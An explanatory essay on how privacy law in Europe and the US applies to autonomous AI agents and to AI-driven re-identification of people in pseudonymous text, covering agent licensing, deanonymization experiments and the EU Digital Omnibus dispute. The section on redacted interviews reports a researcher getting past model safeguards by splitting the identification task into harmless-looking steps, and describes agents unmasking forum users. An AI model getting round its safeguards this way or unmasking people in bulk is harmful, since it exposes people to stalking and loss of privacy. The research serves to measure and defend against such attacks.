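# Privacy law and highly capable AI, and the licensing of autonomous agents

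## What privacy law protects and what an autonomous agent is

Privacy law governs who may collect information about people, what they may do with it, and with whom they may share it. Legislators wrote most of it for record-keepers such as tax offices, hospitals, banks and, later, websites. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains it in new ways. Some AI systems can do work that only intelligence services could do a few years ago, such as identifying who wrote anonymous texts in bulk or finding flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. People have also begun to give AI systems access to their mailboxes and payment cards to run errands for them, and researchers and legislators have proposed registers, licences and audits to keep such software accountable. Whether these measures can work depends on whom the law binds, which differs greatly between Europe and the United States.

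### Two models of privacy law

European law treats privacy and data protection as separate rights. The right to privacy requires respect for a person's private life. Data protection imposes procedural duties on those who handle information about people, whether or not the handling feels intrusive. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) gives the example of anonymised data from a body scanner. Data protection rules do not apply because the data are not personal, but taking the scan still affects the person's autonomy and so engages the right to privacy. Conversely, few people think an employer invades their privacy by keeping a payroll file, but data protection duties still apply to it.

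The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in 2016 and has applied since 2018. It covers only personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Because the definition includes people who are merely identifiable, a file without names is still personal data if somebody could reasonably link it back to the people in it, which specialists call re-identification. A pseudonymous account is also personal data if a determined reader could work out who owns it.

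Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. If a clinic stores its patient files with a cloud company, the clinic is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. If the cloud company starts mining the files for its own advertising, it becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

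A controller needs one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. King and Meinhardt write that consent is the strictest and that the controller's own "legitimate interest" leaves the most latitude. Purpose limitation requires the controller to state a specific purpose when it collects data, and forbids later uses incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation confines the controller to data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". An airline that collects passport numbers for border checks cannot use them in a marketing model without fresh consent, and it should not ask for a passenger's religion to sell a seat. People also have the right to see their data, correct them, in some cases delete them, and refuse certain decisions that a machine makes about them without human involvement.

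These rules descend from the Fair Information Practices, a code for automated record systems written in the United States in the early 1970s. King and Meinhardt point out that its drafters assumed the state needs to collect data about its citizens, and wanted the collection to be fair. This origin matters for AI because the safeguards work best where a known record-keeper collects a known item for a stated reason. They are poorly suited to a system that infers someone's home address from scattered posts, even though the inferred address is itself personal data.

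American law has no single equivalent. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it binds only the government. Police usually violate it if they open a suspect's letters without a warrant. A company that reads its customers' messages on its own initiative may break other laws but does not violate the Fourth Amendment. Since the 1970s, courts have also held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the telephone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It has since narrowed the doctrine for phone location records, which are also the subject of *Chatrie v. United States*.

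Companies must instead comply with statutes. Congress has legislated sector by sector, with separate acts for school records, children's online data, health records and video rentals. When King and Meinhardt surveyed the field in early 2024, there was no general federal consumer privacy act. Twelve states had passed their own laws by 2023, and others have followed. King and Meinhardt judged California's the most far-reaching. It gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale. It also includes purpose limitation and data minimisation, and an agency that can write rules enforces it. Elsewhere, a fact about a person may have strong protection in a hospital's file but hardly any in a data broker's.

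Each model leaves a gap in its limits on government. The GDPR binds public bodies as well as companies, but it does not cover national security, and a separate directive governs the police. In the United States, a company may often gather data that the police would need a warrant to gather themselves, and may then sell or give that data to the police.

### An agent that books a trip

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote two company definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that files an expense claim unattended would arguably meet OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026),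 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set thresholds instead of choosing a definition. To be included in their index of 30 products, a system had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, act on its surroundings and cope with under-specified instructions. In practice, they looked for write access to a computer and at least three calls to outside tools without human help.

The elements that definitions of an AI agent share are enough for legal purposes. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. An autonomous economic agent is an AI agent that can also buy, sell, contract or hold money, for a person or for a company the agent runs.

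Researchers disagree about where this narrower class begins. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent-run commerce, requires a language model that holds some means of payment and transacts without human approval each time. That excludes tools that wait for a person's confirmation and trading bots that follow fixed rules. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) defines the class by function and includes software that can create or discharge obligations, so a simple script with authority over a wallet may qualify. Anybody drafting a licence has to choose between these definitions. One argument for the functional test is that a wrongful payment does the same damage whether a language model or a ten-line script sent it.

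A user might tell an agent to book a trip to New York for next month's conference, and give it access to email and a card. The request leaves out details that the booking requires. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, notes that even an instruction to stay within company policy leaves open whose policy applies. So the agent searches the mailbox for the conference dates, a frequent-flyer number and the employer's rules. It also reads messages from people who never agreed to this, perhaps a colleague's note that she will miss the conference because of surgery. It picks a flight, pays, and sends the passenger's name and date of birth to the airline. In a few minutes, it has processed the personal data of its principal, the user, and of several other people, spent money, and committed the user to a contract.

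Information about the colleague's surgery is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. Purpose limitation affects whether the agent's provider may keep the messages to train its models. Data minimisation affects whether the agent should have had access to the whole mailbox to find one date. In the United States, the card payment leaves a bank record of the kind in *Miller*, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect. It is harder to determine whether the controller is the user, the company that sells the agent, or the developer of the underlying model.

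Such products are already on the market. Booking.com has an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent (2026) in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*. PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) describes a similar service for companies, which runs inside Anthropic's assistant Claude. In a survey of more than 10,000 travellers by the airlines' trade association IATA, 49% had used AI for planning or booking, but that figure doesn't separate those who only asked for ideas from those who gave it their card details. Hoyles, in *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, concludes from the trend that airlines must know who or what is acting for the customer, and with what authority, a need that recurs throughout the debate on agents.

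How autonomous such a product is depends a good deal on how the payment is designed. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports a live test in which an agent from the company Booked AI searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket. The user approved the exact booking and price before payment. The agent paid with a token that stood in for the card number, which stayed in another company's vault. Mastercard's system tied the approval to the transaction, so a mismatch would have stopped the payment, and any further purchase would have needed new approval. The agent did not meet the *SoK* definition of an autonomous financial agent because a human confirmed the purchase, but the same software would meet it if it had a standing allowance of $2,000 a month.

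The trip-booking agent at least has an obvious principal. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, distinguishes agents that act as legally accountable extensions of a particular human from agents that hold their own wallets. If an agent runs a company and keeps the earnings in a wallet it controls, a creditor may struggle to find anyone to sue.

### Registration, licence, certification and audit

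Proposals to make agents answerable use these four words loosely. They place different demands on an operator, and at different times.

| | What it is | Before the agent operates | Once it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Entry in an official list, usually on the applicant's own statement | The applicant says who answers for the agent; some schemes allow this after launch | The registrant keeps the entry up to date |
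| Licence | Permission that an authority grants after review | The applicant passes the review and accepts conditions | The holder obeys the conditions; the authority can withdraw permission |
| Certification | An independent body's finding that a product or provider meets a published standard | The applicant shows that it meets the standard | The holder renews after a set period or a significant change |
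| Audit | An examination of records or systems by someone other than their operator | Nothing, unless a licence or certificate depends on one | The operator keeps records and opens them to the examiner |

Registering the trip-booking agent would let the airline identify whom to pursue if a payment failed, but would not show whether the agent books the right flights. Likewise, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a firm must register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts, but nobody takes this registration as proof of competence. For riskier settings such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, they suggest a digital counterpart of occupational licensing, with minimum standards for how developers train and test an agent before deployment. Certification can be wholly private, and a product without a certificate may still be legal to sell. An audit produces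 findings that somebody else must act on, but grants no permission.

Some designs combine them. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) the registration record of an agent $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(A) = (id_A,\ h(arch),\ prov,\ R_0,\ t_{reg})$$

Here $id_A$ is a unique identifier, $prov$ describes the agent's training, $R_0$ holds its scores from initial audits and $t_{reg}$ is the time of registration. The term $h(arch)$ is a hash of the architecture and weights, a short code that changes if anything in them changes. Any change to either therefore voids the agent's certification and requires a new audit, which stops a developer from certifying one model and running another. Registration also requires more than the applicant's own word. However, the hash would not detect changes to the trip-booking agent's instructions or to the accounts it can reach, which also affect its behaviour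 and which an operator can alter without touching the model.

### In what sense AI rivals states

The claim that AI now rivals states is true of analysis, meaning working out what follows from material already in hand. Cryptography is the clearest case, because states have employed mathematicians for generations to look for weaknesses in it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the findings to the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also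 brought forward their own systems' move to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had by then confirmed the substance of the discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said it concerned algorithms in current use, but he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He thought such work would remain "the domain of national security", although two companies had produced findings of this kind while testing their products.

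Finding a weakness is not enough to read people's messages. Neither company has said what an attack would cost, and an attacker must first obtain the traffic. States have advantages here that no model provides. A government can order a telephone company to hand over records and, in many cases, forbid the company to tell the customer. Its officers can tap a cable, seize a laptop at a border or enter a building. It also has legal immunity for acts that would be crimes if anyone else committed them. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, expressly exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity. Employees of an AI company who used the new weakness to read a stranger's bank traffic would have no such exemption.

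AI companies hold the data that their customers willingly give them, including whole mailboxes, and a state can compel them to disclose it. Companies and governments also share information. The companies passed the December findings to the US government, and Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels before the public did.

### Cost, encryption and law

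Privacy has depended on encryption, on law and, in large part, on the labor needed to find things out. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a suspect for a month took a team of officers. A pseudonymous writer was safe largely because nobody would read everything the writer had published and compare it with the work of thousands of others. An AI system can do that reading cheaply, and researchers have begun to measure how well such systems can re-identify people.

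Encryption is weakening too, though perhaps only for a time. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that automatic updates will bring it to most people who use reputable services and devices. But a new standard cannot protect data that adversaries have already copied, such as a medical record copied in 2024. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 2 December notice in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. It is also hard to see what would make finding things out as difficult as it used to be.

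That makes privacy depend more on law. High costs and sound encryption hold back everyone, including a foreign spy or a hobbyist with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A statute restrains only people whom a court or regulator can identify and reach, and usually after the harm. Under the GDPR's preamble, the cost and time of identifying a person are factors in deciding whether data count as personal, so cheaper identification changes what the law covers as well as how easily people can break it.

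## How AI identifies people in anonymous data, and what that does to the law's scope

Until recently, nobody had good figures for how much effort it takes to identify someone from ordinary writing, such as forum comments or interview transcripts. Several experiments in 2026 showed that it now takes little effort for people who leave a trail on the web. The results are less certain for everyone else.

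### From a comment history to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Each user's public profile linked to their LinkedIn page, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model condensed each user's comments into a description of the person, and the researchers removed names, account handles and personal web addresses. They then gave the description to the agent, which could search the web, and asked it to find the person. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, the wrong one in 25, and nobody in almost all the others.

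The agent made 251 identifications, of which 226 were correct, a precision of 90%. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 targets, a recall of 67%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Including failures, an attacker would need about one and a half attempts per success, so each correct identification would cost roughly 1.50 to 6 dollars. The agent used the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but an investigator might need hours for each person.

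These people were easier to identify than most, because people who publish their name beside their account have little reason to watch what they reveal in comments. Removing the name afterwards doesn't change what the comments reveal. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for real pseudonymous accounts. They expect the error rate to be more representative, since an attacker who finds few clues can decline to guess. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model's confidence is as reliable for people who hide their identity as for people who don't.

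A second test went in the other direction, from a known person to their pseudonymous account, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised every account, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and stronger models compared the candidates and gave a confidence rating. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the stronger models' comparison of the candidates.

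People who have written more are much easier to identify. In a test on Reddit film forums, the researchers split each user's posts into two accounts and tried to rejoin them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Most of these tests assumed that every target had a match to find. Someone who sweeps a whole forum for a few people faces a harder problem, because most of the accounts belong to nobody on the list. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as

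$$\mathrm{Precision}(\pi) = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + \pi \cdot \mathrm{FMR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPIR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of targets who have a match. TPR is the share of those whom the attacker correctly identifies, and FMR is the share whom the attacker links to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Suppose TPR is 40%, and FMR and FPIR are each 1%. If every target has a match, about 98% of the attacker's answers are right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, the figure falls to 29%, so most of the people named are wrongly identified. An attacker can raise this figure by naming people only when more confident, but will then find fewer of them. The researchers calculate that when only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system could still identify about 9% of the targets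 with a match, with 90% of its answers correct.

### Interviews with the names removed

People may reveal more in an interview than in a forum post, because a good interviewer draws out detail with follow-up questions. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 AI-conducted interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the task into steps that each looked harmless.

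Li told Anthropic the next day and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In European terms, the company was justifying the release by consent instead of anonymity. But consent must be informed, and the script for one group had told participants that their answers would not be "personally attributed to you". Lermen and colleagues later used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, and judged that it had named nine correctly. Neither Li nor Lermen's team could check their answers against a list of real names.

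To get around that problem, Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, created mock interviews whose subjects they could already identify. They collected public facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, had a language model turn the facts into interviews about AI at work, and removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. They then tested 15 configurations, each pairing a model with a setting for reasoning and web search. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews, and two of those five used open-weight models.

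Even without web search, three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. Deleting an old web page therefore does not remove its contents from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Attackers can also have the model rate its confidence in each answer and keep only the confident ones, which raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% in six configurations.

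Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews, each of which at least one configuration had already solved. That selection is why the starting figure here is so much higher than 48%.

| Defence | Average accuracy across 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| The same masking, followed by paraphrase | 45.9% |
| False details replace the identifying ones | 34.2% |
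| An instruction tells the model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Researchers commonly mask names when they release text, but this barely helped. At least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the masked interviews, because a job description, a project and a date can together point to one person without a name. False details worked better, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the interviews less useful to honest readers.

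The privacy instruction had the largest average effect but was the least dependable. Under it, one setting of GPT-5.6 Terra named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139 of the 143 interviews. When models withheld a name, they had already found the right one in 37% of cases, and in 58% they still described the person's job, employer or research in detail. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

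As with the Hacker News users, everyone in AgentDoxx had a public web presence and had volunteered their identity. Counting only confident answers, average recall was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as an estimate for the population. When they went through all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, only 43 identifications, or 3.4%, held up under repeated checks. That rate is probably the better guide for someone in a common job with little information online, although the true figure is unknown and new publications and better models are likely to raise it.

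### When identification is "reasonably likely"

Recital 26, a numbered paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, makes cost and time relevant to whether a person is identifiable. It covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, by the controller or another person, given the available technology. A recital does not itself create duties, but courts use it to interpret the articles that do.

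The EU's Court of Justice applied the test in *Breyer* (2016), a dispute over German federal websites that logged their visitors' IP addresses. Only a visitor's internet provider could link an address to a name. The Court still held that the addresses could be personal data for the website operator if the operator could legally obtain the name through the authorities. It added that identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour.

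Identifying someone in a few minutes for a few dollars hardly takes disproportionate effort. An archive of Hacker News comments with the names removed might once have counted as anonymous, because nobody would have paid investigators to work through it. It no longer counts as anonymous for many of its more active users, even though the archive and the statute are unchanged.

The law's scope has grown unevenly. By the logic of the Reddit experiment, an account may be anonymous with one film review but not with fifty. The same redaction may leave a professor's interview as personal data but not an actor's. The holder of a mixed dataset cannot easily separate the personal data from the rest, because the obvious test is to try to identify everyone, which is itself an intrusive use of personal data. The prudent course is to treat the whole dataset as personal.

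Cheap AI does not affect the other half of the Court's limit, which covers cases where the law prohibits identification. Read literally, this half means a legislator could shrink the class of personal data by forbidding re-identification. Treating records as anonymous because of such a ban makes sense when the person holding them is a hospital researcher who works under a permit and has a career to lose, but not when a copy has leaked to people who ignore the ban.

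In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court considered for whom data are personal. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to submit comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, and the Board went to court.

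The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data need not be personal for everyone, and might not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify the people who gave the opinions. Deloitte's position as a recipient did not relieve the Board of its duty to tell commenters who would receive their data. That duty depended on what the Board knew when it collected the comments, and it knew then who the commenters were.

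AI undermines the part of that ruling that concerns the recipient. Keeping the key from Deloitte helps only if Deloitte cannot work out the names some other way, and the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested worked without a key, from the content of the writing. A two-line reply to a consultation may contain too little to identify its writer, but a long complaint that mentions a profession, a town and a date of purchase may contain enough. A company that receives thousands of such complaints can no longer assume that the codes protect the people who wrote them.

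### The dispute over the definition

The European Commission proposed adding a version of the judgment to the GDPR two months later, on 19 November 2025. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a summary by the European Parliament's research service, describes the purpose as giving AI companies more flexibility in using such data.

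The wording, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the definition depend on who holds the information. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that organisation. This goes further than the Court's case law, which treats data as indirectly personal for a company that gives them to someone who can identify the people in them.

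The difference matters when data is sold more than once. Suppose a forum sells coded posts to an analytics firm, which never tries to identify anyone and sells them on to a company with a search agent. Under the proposal, the analytics firm could argue that it held no personal data and so had no duty to secure the posts or vet its customer. The last buyer would still be bound by the law, but that would offer little protection if European regulators couldn't reach it. According to IAPP, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights made this objection, warning that companies in complex processing chains would find it easier to call data "not personal" from their own perspective.

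The board of national data protection authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) also urged legislators to reject a change that "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", and they opposed a plan to let the Commission specify by secondary legislation when coded data stop being personal.

The proposal might have narrowed the law less than either side supposed. Any company can rent a search agent for a few dollars, so few could claim they lacked the means to identify people. The dispute would have shifted to whether a company that could buy such a tool, but has no plan to, is "reasonably likely" to use it. A firm with a clean record and a written policy would probably have argued that it was not, and regulators would have had trouble proving otherwise.

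On 20 February 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, circulated a draft that removed the proposed new definition of personal data and the Commission's power to supplement it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) instead calls for guidelines from the board of national authorities on when coded data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities". The draft keeps the idea that data can be personal for one holder and not for another, but puts it in a recital and leaves regulators to interpret it.

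Governments disagreed about deleting the Commission's definition. France and Poland welcomed the deletion in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Germany opposed it, and its comments in the Council's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) call it "crucial" to put the *SRB* ruling into the articles of the GDPR. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Poland, also asked for the definition to be restored. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's approach gives more power to the regulators whose broad readings made reform necessary.

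On 21 October, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Talks with the European Parliament can start once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading that work, says the definition should stay as it is, according to Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. But the campaign group noyb went through more than 1,000 amendments, and its *Ranking* lists proposals to limit the law's scope among those of the centre-right European People's Party.

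The 2016 definition applies for now, but AI developers may still get much of what they wanted if the law permits more uses of the data it covers. As Rudl explains, the Council's position would let companies train AI on personal data, even uncoded data, on the ground of their own legitimate interest, provided that people can object.

### Whether so broad a law can be obeyed

If a few hundred comments are enough to identify their author, almost any large collection of human writing contains personal data. Every forum, newspaper archive and linguistics department then needs a legal ground for holding that data, must tell people that it has it, and must answer their requests. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum, for example, cannot notify 100,000 past members whose real names she doesn't know. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), by the data policy think tank CIPL, argues that interpreting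 personal data this broadly adds no protection and diverts "finite compliance resources" from the risks that matter. Another possible objection is that nearly everyone would break such a rule, leaving regulators to choose whom to punish.

The GDPR is less rigid than this suggests. Under Article 11, a controller need not identify people merely to comply with the regulation. If it cannot tell which records are whose, it need not fulfil most requests to see or delete data unless the person provides information that identifies their records. Article 14 waives the duty to notify people when the data came from another source and notifying them would take disproportionate effort. Security duties depend on the risk. The gardening volunteer therefore has fairly few duties, including having a defensible reason to keep the posts, protecting them, and not handing them over in bulk to anyone who asks.

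The last item on that list would also do the most against mass identification. Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how fast outsiders can retrieve user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They have little hope that AI companies can detect the attack itself, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask AI to do every day. A definition that exempted coded or pseudonymous text from the law would remove the legal reason for these precautions just when they became worthwhile.

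Germany's comments suggest another way to reduce the burden of compliance, by exempting small and medium-sized firms, low-risk processing and certain non-commercial activities. Exempting firms by size suits this problem badly, because a two-person firm can run the Hacker News experiment over a weekend. An exemption based on risk would suit it better, provided that bulk identification never counts as low-risk. On balance, keeping the definition broad and reducing the duties seems better than narrowing the definition.

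This reply does not cover one part of the GDPR, Article 9, which prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a listed exception applies. The prohibition is just as strict for small operators and modest risks, and any large archive of conversations contains such data.

### Facts that nobody collected

People who never mention an illness can still reveal it through the times of day they post, the side effects they ask about, or the clinic they park near. Language models are good at these deductions. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models inferred location, occupation and income from forum posts. One system in that work extracted personal attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy.

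Such inferences are personal data even when they are wrong. The Court has also applied the stricter rules of Article 9 to data from which sensitive facts can be deduced. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian ethics body was to publish officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that Article 9 applied because the name could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer may well be buying for someone else.

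These rulings made sense when deduction took effort and usually concerned one obvious fact. If they are applied to a system that can deduce something from nearly anything, even a shopping list could count as health data. A natural limit would be to apply Article 9 only when somebody draws the inference or processes the data in order to draw it. The Court made that limit harder to adopt in a 2023 case about Meta, where it said that the prohibition does not depend on the controller's aim or on whether the revealed information is correct. The complaint that nobody can obey the law is strongest on this point.

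The Council of the EU's February draft would let AI developers keep sensitive data that remain in a training set or model by accident, if they had tried to avoid such data and removed what they found. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent anyone from using the data to produce outputs. The draft has no similar exception for others who hold sensitive data by accident, such as a university with a collection of old forum posts.

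California's privacy act addresses inferences more directly, listing those a company draws to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers may ask to see these inferences, even when a company generated them internally from public sources. The act excludes most information that people have made public, so a company that copies a woman's public posts may have no duties to her under the act for the posts themselves, but still have to show her what it inferred from them if she asks.

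### De-identified data in the United States

American statutes depend more on what the holder has done to the data. The federal health privacy rule, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to free patient data from its restrictions. They can remove eighteen kinds of identifiers, including names, telephone numbers and most dates, as long as they have no actual knowledge that the remaining data identifies anyone, or they can have an expert find that the risk of identification is "very small".

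The checklist does not change as attackers improve. It is longer than the list of entities that Wen and Li masked, so their result does not apply directly. But removing the listed identifiers from free-text medical notes could fail for the same reason their masking did. An unusual injury, a trade and a family situation can together identify a patient, even if none of them is on the checklist. The expert's assessment, like the test in Recital 26, depends on the technology available, so an opinion from 2020 that relied on the cost of manual searching should be reviewed.

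In California and several other states, a company may treat data as de-identified if nobody could reasonably link them to a particular person and the company takes measures to keep them that way, publicly commits not to re-identify them, and binds recipients by contract to do the same. Europe has no equivalent for anonymous data, which fall outside the GDPR altogether. The American rule suits a hospital that sends records to a drug company, but it doesn't bind somebody who downloads a public dataset or copies a forum, since that person has made no promises. For patient data, California also prohibits re-identification itself, with some exceptions, so the law applies to the attacker whether or not the records were personal beforehand.

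### Private individuals

When identifying someone costs a few dollars, the attacker may well be a private individual, such as a jealous former partner or a reader who dislikes a reviewer. The GDPR does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", an exemption meant to let people keep address books and family photographs without having to comply with the regulation. The Court of Justice has read it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it denied the exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on an open web page, and in *Ryneš* (2014) it denied it to a Czech householder whose security camera also filmed the public street.

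Somebody who unmasks a pseudonymous reviewer and posts the name online therefore has to comply with the GDPR. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to somebody who finds the name and keeps it to himself. One could argue from *Ryneš* that it does, because he has directed his tools at a stranger outside his own household. But searching the web out of curiosity is arguably a purely personal activity, and the two cases do not settle the point. Laws against stalking and harassment may apply if he acts on what he learned, but usually not before. California's privacy act would not apply to him whether or not he posts the name, because it covers only businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data.

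Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the household exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means for personal processing, so the provider of a search agent may have duties even when its customer has none. If the customer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no such provider.

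## Who answers for an agent that handles personal data

Under the GDPR, only a person, company, public authority or similar body can be a controller, so software cannot be one. When an agent handles personal data, the duties have to fall on a person or organisation behind it. For the trip-booking agent, that could be the traveller, the traveller's employer, the company that sells the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or the airline.

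### Roles in a single booking

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) gave a detailed answer in February 2026 in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. AEPD asks what role each company would have if a human clerk did the job, and then whether the software adds any processing. If an employer replaces the clerk who arranges travel with an agent it runs itself, and the agent consults the same booking services, the roles stay the same and the employer is the controller. If the employer rents the agent as a service, the supplier is a processor, as a travel agency might be. A website that gives the agent timetables but cannot link the query to anyone has no role. AEPD treats a car-hire firm that holds an employee's billing data as a separate controller, and the same must apply to the airline, which keeps passenger records for its own purposes.

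The model's developer is usually one step further removed from the user's data than the agent's provider. If the provider sends each prompt to the developer's servers, the developer acts as a processor for another processor. If the developer keeps the prompts to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. If the provider runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no data from the mailbox.

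The AEPD's guidelines leave out household use, where the roles are harder to assign. Suppose a traveller adds a family holiday to a trip and books it with an agent he pays for himself, and the agent reads a colleague's message about surgery. The household exemption probably covers the traveller, and the provider may argue that it is only a processor acting on his instructions. Processors must keep data secure, but the duty to tell people about the processing and answer their requests falls on controllers. If the provider's argument is right, nobody would have to answer the colleague's requests.

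The argument is weak if the provider makes the important choices. The 2021 general guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the board of national authorities, let a processor choose technical details such as the software, but reserve the "essential means" for the controller, including which data to use, about whom and for how long. An agent decides some of these things while it works. For example, nobody told it to open the colleague's message. The provider's engineers decided how widely it searches and what it remembers, so they had more say in that choice than a traveller who typed one sentence.

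A court could also divide the role. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages. The Court of Justice held that the shop could be jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A judge could assess each step of an agent's booking in the same way.

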